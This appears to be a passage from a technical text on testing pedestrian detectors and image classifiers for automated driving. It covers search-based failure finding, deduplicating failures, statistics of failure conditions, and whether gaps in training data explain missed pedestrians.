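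One of the worst combinations was a small orange minivan, seen from behind, in front of a snowy forest. VGG16, an older classifier, labelled 25% of these pictures as snowploughs. ConvNeXt-B, a newer one, did so for only 1%, so the pictures evidently showed minivans. A third classifier made no consistent error when only one property of an ordinary minivan picture was changed, but it labelled 300 of 1,000 pictures as snowploughs when all the changes were combined. The researchers suspect that the classifiers had learned to associate orange vehicles and snowy forests with snowploughs, and a rear view doesn't show whether the vehicle has a plough.

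They also found 16 real photographs that matched the description. The classifiers they tried labelled between six and eight of them as snowploughs, and even ConvNeXt-B got six wrong. Sixteen hand-picked photographs are too few to give a reliable error rate, but they show that the error also occurs with real images.

In another experiment, with pictures of people, the method found errors that an overall average would hide. One classifier misclassified up to 25% of the pictures of some groups, including old African men with long hair, as "ape".

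PromptAttack has so far been used to test classifiers. Counting a pedestrian detector's misses would require the true box around each person, not just a label for the whole picture. The image generator doesn't record where it draws people, so someone would have to add the boxes. Metzen and colleagues also point out that geometric arrangements are hard to describe in words. A sentence can specify a child with an umbrella on a wet street, but hardly a child 25 metres away whose legs are 60% hidden. If the generator cannot draw some group of people properly, the method cannot test whether a detector finds them.

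### Many copies of one failure

A search that rewards failure can keep scoring well by staying near the first failure it finds. If a detector misses a child in a dark coat 30 metres away, it will probably also miss the child at 30.1 metres, or in a slightly darker coat. The program can use up its simulations finding 100 failures that all have the same cause. In the reinforcement-learning experiment at the pedestrian crossing, for example, the average reward hardly changed in the last 2,000 simulations, which suggests that the network kept producing much the same kind of scene.

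One remedy is to reject any scene too similar to an earlier one. Another is to measure how different the failures are. Ebadi and colleagues did this by calculating the distance between the failures' parameter values, which averaged 4.1 to 4.7 for evolutionary search and 3.2 to 4.2 for random testing. But scenes can differ in many parameters and still fail for the same reason. The distance in this experiment included the colour of the pedestrian's clothes, although Apollo was given the pedestrian's true position and did not need to see the clothes.

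Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, instead compare what happened in the failures. They tested two driving programs in a simple two-dimensional motorway simulation with two cars and no pedestrians or camera images. The second car first learned by reinforcement learning to provoke collisions with the tested car. An evolutionary search then varied the starting conditions while the second car repeated the actions that had caused earlier collisions. Within a combined limit of 4,000 simulations, the two stages found about 60% to 70% more valid failures than reinforcement learning alone.

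Dynasto removes near-duplicates at two points. During the evolutionary search, it discards a new scene if its parameters differ from those of earlier scenes by less than 1.5% of their range on average. After the search, it compares the positions and speeds of the cars in the last eight time steps before each collision and treats very similar endings as one failure. The researchers set the similarity threshold using about 100 scenarios they had sorted by hand.

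The remaining failures can still belong to the same type, so Dynasto turns each into a sequence of events, such as "second car cuts in, second car brakes, collision". It counts the events it must add, remove or replace to turn one sequence into another, and groups failures whose sequences need few changes. About 200 distinct failures for each driving program fell into about 12 groups. For a pedestrian test, a sequence might be "comes out from behind a van, detected, lost, hit". Engineers can examine one or two examples from each group before they look for causes.

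Counting groups of failures instead of individual failures can change which method looks best. When Humeniuk and colleagues replaced the evolutionary stage with random starting conditions, they found fewer failures but not significantly fewer groups. A team that wants to know how many different ways its detector can fail may therefore gain less from guided search than the number of failures suggests.

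### Impossible scenes and unavoidable collisions

A search also exploits any unrealistic scene that the domain model permits. If the model allows a pedestrian to stand partly inside a wall, and the detector misses such pedestrians, the search will generate more of these scenes. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) reviews 110 studies of rare, risky situations for automated cars and lists the realism of scenarios among the recurring limitations.

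Limits on the parameters prevent some of these scenes. Karunakaran and colleagues drew walking speeds from a distribution based on earlier measurements, with a mean of 1.46 metres per second and a standard deviation of 0.24. Tuncali and colleagues allowed speeds from 1.5 to 6 metres per second, so some of their pedestrians sprinted into the road at more than 20 km/h, which is possible but rare.

A test can be unfair even when its parameter values are realistic. In the parked-car scene of Tuncali and colleagues, the car's initial speed was between 36 and 108 km/h, and it was 1.4 seconds away when the pedestrian was directly in front of it. If the car reacted only then, with a half-second delay and dry-road braking of 7 m/s², it could stop in time only from about 45 km/h or less. At higher speeds, it would avoid a collision only if it detected the pedestrian earlier or the pedestrian left the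 lane in time. The researchers warn that a powerful enough opponent can force a collision that no car could avoid.

Dynasto therefore counts a collision as valid only if the tested car had a chance to prevent it. It discards collisions in which the second car cut in or braked too close in front of the tested car, or accelerated into it from behind. The safe distance behind another car in the same lane follows from the speeds of the rear and front cars, *v*ᵣ and *v*f:

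safe distance = (*v*ᵣ² − *v*f²) / (2*a*) + *v*ᵣ·*t* + 5 m

The researchers set the braking deceleration *a* to 5 m/s² and the reaction time *t* to 0.2 seconds. If both cars are travelling at 25 m/s, the safe distance is 10 metres. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, it would be 17.5 metres. If a car 12 metres ahead brakes hard and the tested car hits it, the collision is the tested car's fault when the assumed reaction time is 0.2 seconds, but the test is unfair when it is 0.5 seconds.

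The learning program received 30 points for a valid collision and a penalty for an invalid one. The penalty grew with the shortfall in distance. This program found more valid failures than an earlier program that was rewarded for every collision. The earlier program did worse than an evolutionary search that fixed the second car's actions in advance, so it had apparently learned to cause many collisions that were useless for testing.

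For pedestrians, a similar rule could require that the car is farther away than its stopping distance when the person first becomes visible. But testers should mark collisions that fail this rule instead of deleting them, because the detector can still affect how badly the person is hurt. If someone steps out 15 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h on a dry road, the car cannot stop in time. It hits them at about 32 km/h if the detector finds them immediately, and at about 48 km/h if detection takes another half-second.

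Single images need a different check because they involve no braking. Metadata on visible pixels can rule out pedestrians who are almost completely hidden, but a person usually has to look at the picture to spot odd poses and overlapping objects.

### Why a failure count is not a failure rate

Even a list of valid, distinct failures does not show how often the detector would fail on the road, because the program concentrates its tests on conditions where failures are likely. Suppose it simulates 1,000 encounters, 600 of them with a child in a dark coat on a rainy night. The detector misses 240 of these children and four of the other 400 pedestrians, so it fails in about 24% of the tests. To estimate a rate for real traffic, the tester has to weight each condition's miss rate by that condition's share of real encounters.

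If the dangerous condition makes up one real encounter in 10,000, the result is about 1%, almost all of it from the ordinary encounters. Even this estimate assumes that the detector behaves the same on rendered and real images, and that the scenes within each condition are typical, whereas a search also picks the worst positions and backgrounds.

Testers can correct for a deliberate choice of scenes if they know how likely the program was to draw each one. In this method, called importance sampling, they weight each result by the scene's probability in real traffic divided by its probability in the test. If 5% of real encounters happen at night but half of the test scenes do, each night scene gets a weight of 0.1 and each day scene a weight of 1.9. This is difficult with annealing and evolutionary search because each scene depends on the results of earlier ones, so its probability is usually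 unknown.

For the same reason, a search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety. If 300 random scenes contain no failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the detector fails in less than 1% of the scenes the program can generate. A guided search that finds no failure in 300 simulations gives no such limit, because it may have tested only one harmless part of the domain. A team that needs a failure rate as well as examples of failures therefore has to reserve some of its simulations for random scenes.

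## Finding the conditions behind a group of misses

A search or a set of planned tests produces a list of missed pedestrians with metadata for each. A failure condition is more useful to engineers than this list. It is a combination of parameter values under which misses are much more frequent, such as "dark clothing and more than 30% occlusion".

To find such a condition, testers have to compare the pedestrians the detector missed with those it found. If 60% of the missed pedestrians wear dark clothing, the clothing doesn't explain the misses if 60% of the found pedestrians wear it too. Similar shares are quite likely after a guided search, because the program renders many variants of the same dangerous scene.

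### Changing one parameter at a time

The simplest comparison is a sweep, in which the tester changes one parameter in steps and plots the result. VALERIE's developers did this for occlusion with about 30,000 frames, each containing one person. They varied the person's position and orientation on the pavement and in the road, with other objects hiding the person to varying degrees. They ran two segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes and fitted a smooth curve to each network's results. The Detectron2 model's performance began to decline when about 35% of the person was hidden, and DeepLabV3+'s at about 15%.

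Results for individual frames scattered widely around both curves, because sunlight, shadows and the person's direction varied along with the occlusion. The two percentages are approximate, because the curves were cubic polynomials, which cannot show a sudden drop. The developers measured the share of correctly labelled pixels, so the curves don't show how many people a car would have missed.

A sweep of one parameter shows more when everything else stays fixed. Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026) did this for low light in *Making the Discrete Continuous*, using a 2025 detector that works on RAW images, the unprocessed readings of a camera sensor. They measured illumination as the average number of electrons per pixel in the box around a person, since more light releases more electrons in the sensor.

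They first sorted real photographs of people into ten brightness bands. The detector's mean average precision, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, was 0.32 in the darkest band and 0.28 in the brightest. This comparison could have hidden harm from darkness, because the darkest band covered a more than tenfold range, from 3 to 34 electrons, and the people in the bands also differed in size. Size has a large effect, as the score was 0.11 for people with the smallest boxes and 0.36 in the next size band.

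The researchers then took 500 brightly lit people and darkened each picture in steps. A RAW pixel value *y* depends on the number of electrons *x*:

y = g·x + b + ε

*g* is the gain, the camera's amplification of the signal, *b* is a fixed offset and ε is noise from the electronics. The program calculates *x* from the pixel value, reduces it to the desired light level, including the random variation of weak light, and converts the result back to a pixel value. The gain stayed the same in one series, while in the other the program raised it as a camera's automatic ISO setting would. With a tenth of the light, the gain was ten times as high, so the picture became noisier but not darker.

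| Electrons per pixel | Score with unchanged gain | Score with raised gain |
|---|---|---|
| 965 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 101 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 33 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 11 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

Low light reduced the score in both series, but the detector failed completely only when the camera did not compensate for it. The real photographs included no dark scenes without this compensation, which helps to explain why their scores varied so little.

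Pais and colleagues checked the artificial darkness by comparing darkened pictures with real dark photographs of people of similar size. With the gain adjusted to match, the darkened pictures scored 0.31 and the real ones 0.30. Without the adjustment, the darkened pictures scored 0.26. The method therefore imitates the sensor well, at least for this detector. However, it darkens the whole picture evenly, while headlights and street lamps leave some parts of a real street bright and others black.

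### Two mild conditions that are dangerous together

In the low-light study, the way the camera set its gain made no difference at 965 electrons and a difference of 0.18 at 11. When the effect of one parameter depends on the value of another, statisticians call this an interaction. A sweep of a single parameter can miss it, as these invented miss rates show:

| Clothing | Day | Dusk |
|---|---|---|
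| Pale | 2% | 4% |
| Dark | 3% | 25% |

A tester who starts with pale clothing by day and changes only the clothing sees the miss rate rise from 2% to 3%. Changing only the light raises it to 4%. If the two effects simply added up, people in dark clothing at dusk would have a miss rate of 2 + 1 + 2 = 5%. The actual rate is 25%, so the interaction is 20 percentage points. The same number follows from comparing the effect of dark clothing at dusk with its effect by day:

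interaction = (25 − 4) − (3 − 2) = 20 percentage points

Pooling all the data causes a different mistake. If each cell has the same number of people, the miss rate is 14% for dark clothing and 3% for pale. The tester would then report dark clothing as a failure condition, even though it hardly matters by day.

Interactions also need more data than single effects because their estimates combine the errors of four miss rates. With 200 people per cell, the 95% margin of error for this interaction is about 7 percentage points. With 20 per cell, it is about 23, so the tester could not be confident that there is an interaction.

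With more parameters, testers can use logistic regression, which estimates how each condition changes the odds of a miss, the miss rate *p* divided by 1 − *p*. For clothing and light, the model is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁·dark + β₂·dusk + β₃·dark·dusk

where "dark" and "dusk" are 1 if the condition applies and 0 otherwise. The table gives β₁ = 0.42, β₂ = 0.71 and β₃ = 1.66. Since e^1.66 is about 5.3, the odds of missing someone in dark clothing at dusk are about five times what the two separate effects predict. The regression reports this only if the tester includes the last term. With twenty parameters there are 190 possible terms for pairs alone, so the tester has to choose among them or have a program do so.

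### Rules with thresholds

Decision trees, which Ben Abdessalem and colleagues used to steer a search, produce rules with thresholds instead of coefficients. To build a tree, the program tries every possible threshold for each parameter, such as occlusion above 10%, 20% or 30%, and keeps the split that best separates missed from detected pedestrians. It then repeats this within each of the two groups.

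Suppose a detector misses 250 of 5,000 pedestrians, and one branch of the tree ends in "dark clothing and more than 30% occlusion". This group contains 400 people, of whom the detector missed 120. The miss rate is 30% inside the group and 2.8% outside it. The rule accounts for 48% of all misses, so more than half need another explanation. A team should report both the miss rate inside the group and the group's share of all misses, because a rule that covers three people, two of them missed, has a high miss rate but accounts for less than 1% of the misses.

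The threshold is only as precise as the spacing of the tested values. If the tester rendered people only at 20% and 40% occlusion, the boundary could lie anywhere between the two. A decision tree may also pick a parameter that is merely correlated with the cause. Distant people are small in the image, for example, so the tree may split on distance when size causes the misses.

Because the tree chooses one split at a time, it can overlook two conditions that matter only in combination. For example, a detector might miss people in pale coats in front of pale walls and people in dark coats in front of dark walls. If all four combinations are equally common, the miss rate is the same for both coat colours and for both wall colours, so neither parameter looks useful for the first split. A measure of the contrast between the person and the background would describe both cases with one number.

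### Twenty-one factors and six detectors

Smajić's thesis, written in cooperation with Volkswagen, includes boundary edge strength among its 21 factors. This is the average change in brightness along a person's outline, and it is low for someone in a black jacket in front of a dark building. Other factors come from the image (brightness, contrast, texture), the person's bounding box (height, shape, occlusion, distance) or the simulator's records (fog, wet roads, position of the sun). Bayzidi, Smajić and colleagues published the study as a conference paper, *Performance Limiting Factors of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2022).

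Smajić tested six detectors, all designed before 2020, on 145,518 synthetic images from KI Absicherung. He also tested five of them on 500 real images from CityPersons. To concentrate on dangerous misses, he defined his own safety metric. A pedestrian counts as safety-relevant within 50 metres of the car, unless their box overlaps heavily with that of someone nearer. A detection needs an IoU of only 0.25, because finding a person matters more here than outlining them exactly. The metric combines two rates:

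recall = relevant pedestrians found / all relevant pedestrians

precision = correct detections / all detections

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

He set each detector's confidence threshold to give the highest F1 on separate validation images. F1 weights misses and false alarms equally, which is questionable for a safety metric. Mask R-CNN had the highest F1 on the synthetic images, 0.933, yet it missed 10.6% of the relevant pedestrians. The overlap rule can also exclude a child who is partly hidden behind an adult at the kerb.

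For every factor, Smajić plotted recall or F1 against its value. Some of the patterns differed between synthetic and real images:

| Factor | Synthetic images | Real images |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | marked decline from about 40%, collapse above 90% | roughly steady decline |
| Weak outline | recall about 50% lower | recall about 50% lower |
| Very bright person | recall more than 30% lower | no clear effect |
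| Person close to the car | recall lower | recall highest |
| Dense fog | F1 more than 50% lower | not recorded |
| Wet road | F1 almost 10% lower | not recorded |

He accepted 16 of the 21 factors as limiting performance. Four had a strong effect on both datasets: occlusion, a weak outline, low entropy (little variation in brightness within the person's box) and an unusual box shape. He rejected the other five: overall brightness, overall contrast, the difference in contrast between person and background, lens flare and vignetting (darkening towards the edges of the image).

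Some of these 16 factors overlap. Distance, box height and the number of visible pixels all largely reflect how big a person appears. Smajić judged each graph by eye and did not test combinations, so he could not separate the factors' effects. For example, the detectors did worst under a clear sky, but he suspects that something else in those scenes was responsible.

The verdicts also depend on how much data there was. Smajić rejected lens flare because too few images contained it, and he notes that the rejected factors may still have an effect. CityPersons has no occlusion labels, so he estimated occlusion with a regression model trained on synthetic people. Its estimates were off by an average of about 10 percentage points on other synthetic people, and their error on real people is unknown. Feifel and colleagues likewise had to derive properties of real pedestrians from pixel labels because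 the photographs lack a simulator's records.

Bayzidi and colleagues define a limiting factor as one whose effect does not come from rare training examples. Box shape hardly meets this definition, because Smajić attributes the drop at least partly to a shortage of unusually shaped boxes in the training data. The study also had no list of true causes to check its findings against, so it cannot show how many are right.

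### Grouping the images of failures

Regression and decision trees can use only what someone recorded. If the missed people all carry umbrellas but the metadata has no entry for umbrellas, neither method will find the condition. Clustering works on the images themselves. A pretrained network turns each failure image into a long list of numbers that describe its visual features, a second program condenses the list, and a third groups images with similar numbers. An engineer then looks at some images from each group and names what they have in common.

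Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, compared 99 versions of this procedure. To know the right answers, they created failures themselves. They took images that a network handled correctly and changed them until it failed, for example by drawing a mask or sunglasses on a face, by darkening or blurring the picture, or by adding noise. They mixed these with images on which the network had failed from the start and measured how well the clusters separated the known causes:

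purity of a cluster = images with its most common known cause / all images in the cluster

A cluster in which 47 of the 50 images show a mask has a purity of 94%. The best versions reached an average purity of 94.3% and produced clusters for 96.7% of the known causes. They also worked when a cause accounted for less than 10% of the failures. The most successful version combined features from a pretrained network with UMAP, which condenses the features, and DBSCAN, which finds dense groups of similar images.

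Pedestrian misses are probably harder to group by cause than the failures in the comparison. Of the six networks compared, four monitor people inside a car, one predicts steering angles and one locates other cars, and none of them detects pedestrians. The causes of failure added to the images are conspicuous, and each altered image has only one, so the experiment doesn't show whether clustering can recover a combination such as dark clothing and occlusion. Attaoui and colleagues say they cannot accurately assess the clusters for the networks' original failures, because nobody knows all the causes. A street scene may also contain ten people, only one of whom the detector missed. Clustering whole pictures might group them by their buildings, so testers would have to cluster cut-outs of the missed people.

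The result is a group of images, and someone still has to identify the condition they share. In an earlier user study by the same team, engineers could identify the cause from five random images per cluster. But a cluster contains only failures, so if everyone in it stands on a wet road, the tester still has to check how often the detector found people on wet roads.

### Small samples and repeated frames

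A slice with no misses may simply be too small to contain one. Setting the chance of seeing no miss among *n* independent pedestrians, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, to 5% gives the highest miss rate *p* that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a detector misses none of n people, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A detector that finds all 30 children in dark coats at night could therefore still have a miss rate of nearly 10% for them. The rate is just as uncertain when there are a few misses. With three misses among 20 people, the estimate is 15%, but the 95% interval runs from about 5% to 36%.

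The opposite error occurs when testers look at many slices. Suppose a detector misses 5% of pedestrians under all conditions, and a tester runs it on 20 pedestrians for each of the 321 permitted pairs of values in the Bosch box. On average, about five pairs will show a miss rate of 20% or more by chance. A tester who reports only those pairs will mistake chance results for failure conditions.

A common protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error probability by the number of tests. With 321 tests, 5% becomes 0.016%, and a slice of 20 people needs at least seven misses to count as a discovery. This prevents nearly all false discoveries but also hides real ones, since a slice with a true miss rate of 20% would reach seven misses only about 9% of the time. The tree algorithm that Attaoui and colleagues used to compare their 99 versions has a similar safeguard, which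 makes a split harder to accept the more parameters it tests.

In simulation, testers can do better by using the first set of images only to pick suspicious slices and then rendering new scenes for those. With 200 new pedestrians in each, a slice with a true miss rate of 20% will have about 40 misses, and an ordinary one about ten. Testers then need to correct for multiple comparisons only across the few slices in the second round.

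All these calculations assume independent results, but misses in consecutive video frames tend to come in runs. For sequences of *m* frames each, the effective number of observations is roughly

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

where ρ measures how similar the results within a sequence are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Ten sequences of 30 frames give 300 frames, but with ρ = 0.8 they are worth only about 12 independent ones. If none of the 300 contains a miss, the upper limit for the miss rate is therefore not 1% but more than 20%.

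The same problem arises when a simulator uses one 3D model repeatedly. SMIRK's tests contained more than 67,000 images of a construction worker, all showing the same 3D model. They measure the miss rate for this figure very precisely but provide little evidence about other construction workers. Similarly, the low-light study's series with unchanged gain has 13,500 darkened pictures, made from 500 people at 27 light levels. Using the same people at every level makes the levels easier to compare, but the sample still contains only 500 different people.

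When testers divide the data into one part for finding a condition and another for checking it, they should therefore keep all frames of a sequence, and ideally all images of a 3D model, in the same part. Otherwise a rule that fits only the pedestrians it was found on can seem to hold for new ones.

### Changing only the suspected cause

Even a condition that still predicts misses in new data may only be correlated with their cause. If the people in dark coats also happen to stand farther away, clothing will seem to matter when distance is the cause. In a simulator, testers can check this by rendering each scene twice and changing only the coat.

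Suppose testers render 200 people at dusk, all about 40% hidden, once in a dark coat and once in a pale one. The detector misses ten people in both versions, 40 only in the dark coat and two only in the pale one. Only the 42 people whose results differ help to decide whether the coat matters. If it didn't, the detector would miss about half of them in each coat, and a split as uneven as 40 to two would be practically impossible.

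The testers then repeat the comparison with the same people in full view. If the dark coat adds almost no misses there, it is dangerous only when the person is partly hidden. The testers also need several dark coats and several 3D people, because one coat might have an unusual texture. The comparison shows that the coat causes misses in these scenes, but not why. The training data may contain too few similar people, or the picture may have too little contrast.

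## Checking whether gaps in the training data explain the misses

More training images should help if a detector misses people in dark coats because its training data includes too few of them, but they may help little if the coats are hard to see. Testers therefore look in the training data for the conditions in which the detector fails. If they find a gap, they still have to check whether it causes the misses.

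### Completeness and representativeness

Training data are complete if every permitted combination of conditions occurs at least once, which testers can measure as the t-wise coverage of the training images. They are representative if conditions occur as often as they do in the operational design domain (ODD). A training set with a single picture of a child at night is complete for that pair of values, although a detector learns very little from one picture.

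The European aviation regulator, EASA, expects developers to demonstrate both properties for the data behind a safety-critical neural network. It doesn't specify how to measure them or what values are good enough. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, propose a procedure and try it on networks that tell pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Their main measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the target share *P* of each value with its actual share *Q* in the data:

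D = sum of P · ln(P / Q)

It is zero if the shares agree and grows as the data neglect values that should be common. The second measure, Cramér's V, is based on the chi-squared statistic, which adds up the squared differences between actual and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. For *n* examples,

V = √(χ² / n)

Suppose 20% of the encounters in an ODD happen at night, but only 3% of the training images show night scenes. The divergence is 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.97) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.03), or about 0.23, and V is about 0.43. On the scales that Stefani and colleagues suggest as engineering guidance, the divergence is "moderate" but V is a "fail". Because the labels can differ like this, a team shouldn't rely on just one.

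If a value is missing entirely, such as when there are no night images, the divergence is infinite. To avoid this, the researchers replace the empty share with one in a million. This gives a divergence of 2.26 in the night example, whereas one in a thousand would give 0.88. Both values are clear failures, but their size is a poor measure of how harmful the gap is.

The researchers also tried the ordinary chi-squared test, which they used to classify results as "same" or "different", but it is too sensitive for large datasets. If 79.8% of a million images showed daytime scenes instead of the intended 80%, the difference would be highly statistically significant, although V would be only 0.005.

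In the aviation data, the simulated encounters spanned 93% of the permitted range of relative altitudes and filled 90 of its 100 subdivisions. The divergence was still 1.04, a clear failure, because most encounters had the two aircraft within 500 feet of each other vertically, while the target was a much broader bell curve. The researchers had assumed that target, and they acknowledge that this choice partly explains the result. They recommend deriving targets from real operations where possible. A pedestrian-detection team would need to know, for example, what share of real encounters involve someone in dark clothing, and it may have to measure this first.

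Stefani and colleagues put the representativeness check before the completeness check, because images added to correct the shares also change which combinations occur. Images added for missing combinations change the shares in turn, so a team has to repeat both checks. In their paper, they carry out only the representativeness check.

Even data that pass both checks can have too few examples of a dangerous combination. The representativeness check measures each parameter separately, so the data can contain the right share of children and the right share of night scenes but hardly any children at night. The completeness check requires only one such example. If children at night are rare in real traffic, even a fully representative training set will contain few of them. A team may therefore want to include dangerous conditions more often than they occur in real traffic.

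Requiring a minimum number of examples of each combination is a practical compromise. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, count up to *n* examples of each, which is the weighted coverage described earlier with every weight set to *n*. Setting *n* to 1 gives ordinary completeness, and a higher *n* shows which combinations occur but are scarce. In more than 200,000 scenarios from German motorways, every combination of ten kinds of scenario and 18 descriptive tags occurred at least ten times, but some occurred fewer than 100 times.

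The same data also showed that the list of scenarios was incomplete. About 25% of the recorded moments fitted none of the ten kinds, and adding one more, "no vehicle ahead", would have covered them all. The motorway data contain no pedestrians, but a detection team could check its domain model in the same way by counting the people in its training images who fit no value in the model, such as someone in a wheelchair.

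### Class pairs in Cityscapes and A2D2

For most real photographs, nobody has recorded clothing, age or weather. When Gladisch and colleagues measured the completeness of two public datasets, they therefore used the pixel labels, the only information available for every image. They treated each class, such as person, car or tunnel, as a parameter with two values, present or absent. A class counted as present if it covered at least 50 pixels.

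| Dataset | Images | Classes | Pairs of values | Pairs that occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, training | 2,307 | 34 | 2,244 | 89.8% |
| Cityscapes, validation | 464 | 34 | 2,244 | 82.9% |
| A2D2 (Audi's street recordings) | 10,557 | 38 | 2,812 | 96.4% |

About 229 pairs are missing from the Cityscapes training images, but most of these gaps are trivial. Three labels, which account for 195 of the missing pairs, have the same value in every image: the recording car's own bodywork and an area excluded from evaluation are always present, and the licence-plate label never appears. Without these labels, coverage would be about 98%. Four more pictures would complete the set, but three of them would have to be taken without the recording car in view.

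The validation images have at least one real gap. None of them shows a tunnel, so they can't be used to test how a detector performs in one. In A2D2, the classes with the most missing pairs include speed bumps and rain or dirt on the lens.

These percentages give almost no information about the pedestrians in the dataset. The combination "person present, car present" counts as covered once a single image shows a car and 50 pixels of a distant person. A dataset could reach 100% without showing any children, anyone in a dark coat or anyone within 30 metres.

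### Labels for clothing, age and skin colour

Finding gaps that matter to a pedestrian detector requires labelling the images with these properties. People can do this by hand, and *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023) proposes a format that attaches such properties to the box around each person. Hand labelling is slow and expensive for large datasets, so researchers have turned to vision-language models, which relate images to text.

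CLIP, a vision-language model, converts a picture and a sentence into lists of numbers that are similar if the two match. A program cuts a pedestrian out of the photograph, compares the cut-out with descriptions such as "a young person" and "an adult", and assigns the label that fits best. *Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses the same family of models to label driving scenes by finding the most similar images that already have labels, and compares the results with those of GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI.

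Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues checked CLIP's labels for individual pedestrians by hand on three datasets, one of them from railways (*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, 2025). They looked at 60 cut-outs per label. The first number in the table is precision, the share of people with a label who have the property. The second is recall, the share of people with the property who received the label.

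| Label | BDD100K | Cityscapes | RailSem19 (railway) |
|---|---|---|---|
| young | 69% / 93% | 56% / 97% | 42% / 94% |
| adult | 95% / 76% | 99% / 70% | 97% / 55% |
| bright clothing | 81% / 30% | 85% / 23% | 79% / 66% |
| dark clothing | 76% / 96% | 65% / 97% | 82% / 89% |
| dark skin | 82% / 92% | 55% / 71% | 56% / 76% |
| white skin | 99% / 96% | 95% / 91% | 89% / 75% |
| construction worker | – | – | 65% / 55% |

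Errors of this size can lead a team to misidentify the gaps in its training data. The true number of people with a property is roughly the number labelled with it, multiplied by the precision and divided by the recall. For every 100 people CLIP labels as brightly dressed in Cityscapes, the dataset contains about 370 brightly dressed people. For every 100 it labels as young, there are only about 58 young people. A team that trusted the labels would collect more images of brightly dressed people, which it already has, and believe it had nearly twice as many young people as it does.

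The figures also come from the easier cases. The researchers removed pedestrians who cover few pixels, because even a human often cannot tell their age or gender. In earlier work, CLIP did well on portraits and worse on street pedestrians, who may be badly lit, partly hidden or in unusual poses. Detectors also tend to miss these pedestrians, so the labels are least reliable for the people whose labels testers need most.

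### Missed assets in VALERIE

VALERIE's developers rendered 2,640 images and used them to test SSD, an older detector trained on synthetic data. They counted only people who should have been easy to find. The person's box had to be more than a tenth of the image's width and more than a tenth of its height, and other objects could hide no more than a quarter of the body.

The detector missed six of the assets at least once:

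- a woman in traditional Arab dress that veils her
- a man in traditional Arab dress
- a woman in summer clothes, whom it missed only a few times
- a paramedic in blue
- a man in jeans and a jacket
- a physician in white, whom it never found

The developers concluded that the physician and the two people in Arab dress were probably absent from the training data, and that adding such people would fix the failure. This is plausible because a detector trained on people with visible arms and legs may not recognise someone in a long robe. But the developers inferred the gap from the misses and did not report how many similar people were in the training images.

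White clothing could also have made the physician hard to detect. Smajić's detectors did worse on very bright people in synthetic images. The miss of the man in jeans is also hard to explain by a gap in the training data, because such ordinary clothes should be common in any training set. Testers with access to the training assets could count the people in white coats. If there were several, their absence from the training data could not explain why the physician was missed.

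### Rare and common assets in CARLA

Gannamaneni, Houben and Akila carried out that count in *Semantic Concept Testing in Autonomous Driving* (2021). They added a sensor to the CARLA simulator that records the asset used for each visible pedestrian. They then trained the segmentation network DeepLabv3+ five times, from different random starting points, on 7,394 images from one virtual town, all in daylight and the same weather.

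For the test, they placed each of CARLA's 26 pedestrian assets (20 adults and six children) at the same spot 12 metres ahead of the car and turned it to face different ways. If the training data determined the results, the assets that appeared most often should have had the highest IoU, but only some did. Asset 26, an adult, was common in the training data and scored well. Asset 8 scored about as well with far fewer appearances, and asset 12, a child, scored worse than asset 26 although it appeared equally often.

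Size could also explain the child's result. CARLA's children are about half as tall as its adults, so they cover far fewer pixels at the same distance. A tester who saw only the scores might have reported that the network had learned too little about children and requested more training images of them.

The researchers repeated the test at night, using conditions that were missing from the network's training data. Scores fell sharply for every asset, even though each one stood under a street lamp. The children's IoU fell below 5%. Among the adults, asset 15 had scored well by day but lost much more than assets 4 and 26.

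These results are compatible with VALERIE's if leaving a condition out of the training data does more harm than including it rarely. The CARLA assets differed in how often they appeared, whereas night did not appear at all, and the physician may not have either. But night scenes are also harder in themselves, and the researchers did not train a network on them for comparison. A training gap could therefore explain the collapse, but it may not account for all of it.

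In a third test, which placed one adult at many positions, the network did worse when the person stood on grass, six or seven metres to the right of the car. CARLA's pedestrians walk mostly on pavements and crossings, so the training images contained few people on grass. Counting assets would not reveal this gap. The lower score could again come from the shortage of examples or from the background itself.

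### Separating rarity from difficulty

Testers can remove the effect of size by comparing people with the same height in pixels. In a simple camera model, a person of height *H* at distance *d* appears

h = f · H / d

pixels tall, where *f* is the focal length in pixels. A child half as tall as an adult therefore looks as tall at 12 metres as the adult does at 24.

Suppose a detector misses 12% of children at 12 metres, 2% of adults at 12 metres, and 9% of adults at 24 metres, where they have the same pixel height as the children. The miss rate for children is 10 percentage points higher than for adults at the same distance, but only 3 points higher than for adults at the same pixel height. Most of the 10-point difference therefore comes from size in the image, and more pictures of children would probably not remove it. Only the remaining 3 points could come from a shortage of children in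 the training data, and they might also come from children's proportions or movements.

The comparison is imperfect because the distant adult appears against a different background, perhaps through thicker haze. In a simulator, testers can avoid this by shrinking the adult asset to the child's height and placing it on the same spot. Such a figure never occurs on the road, though, so its unfamiliarity may itself affect detection. If both comparisons give similar results, the conclusion is more secure.

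The paired renderings described above change the pedestrian's coat but keep distance and size fixed. If the detector misses a pedestrian in a dark coat against a dark wall but not against a pale one, low contrast is the more likely cause. If it misses a pedestrian in a white medical coat against every background and in every light, but finds one in a white raincoat, the most likely cause is that the garment is unfamiliar.

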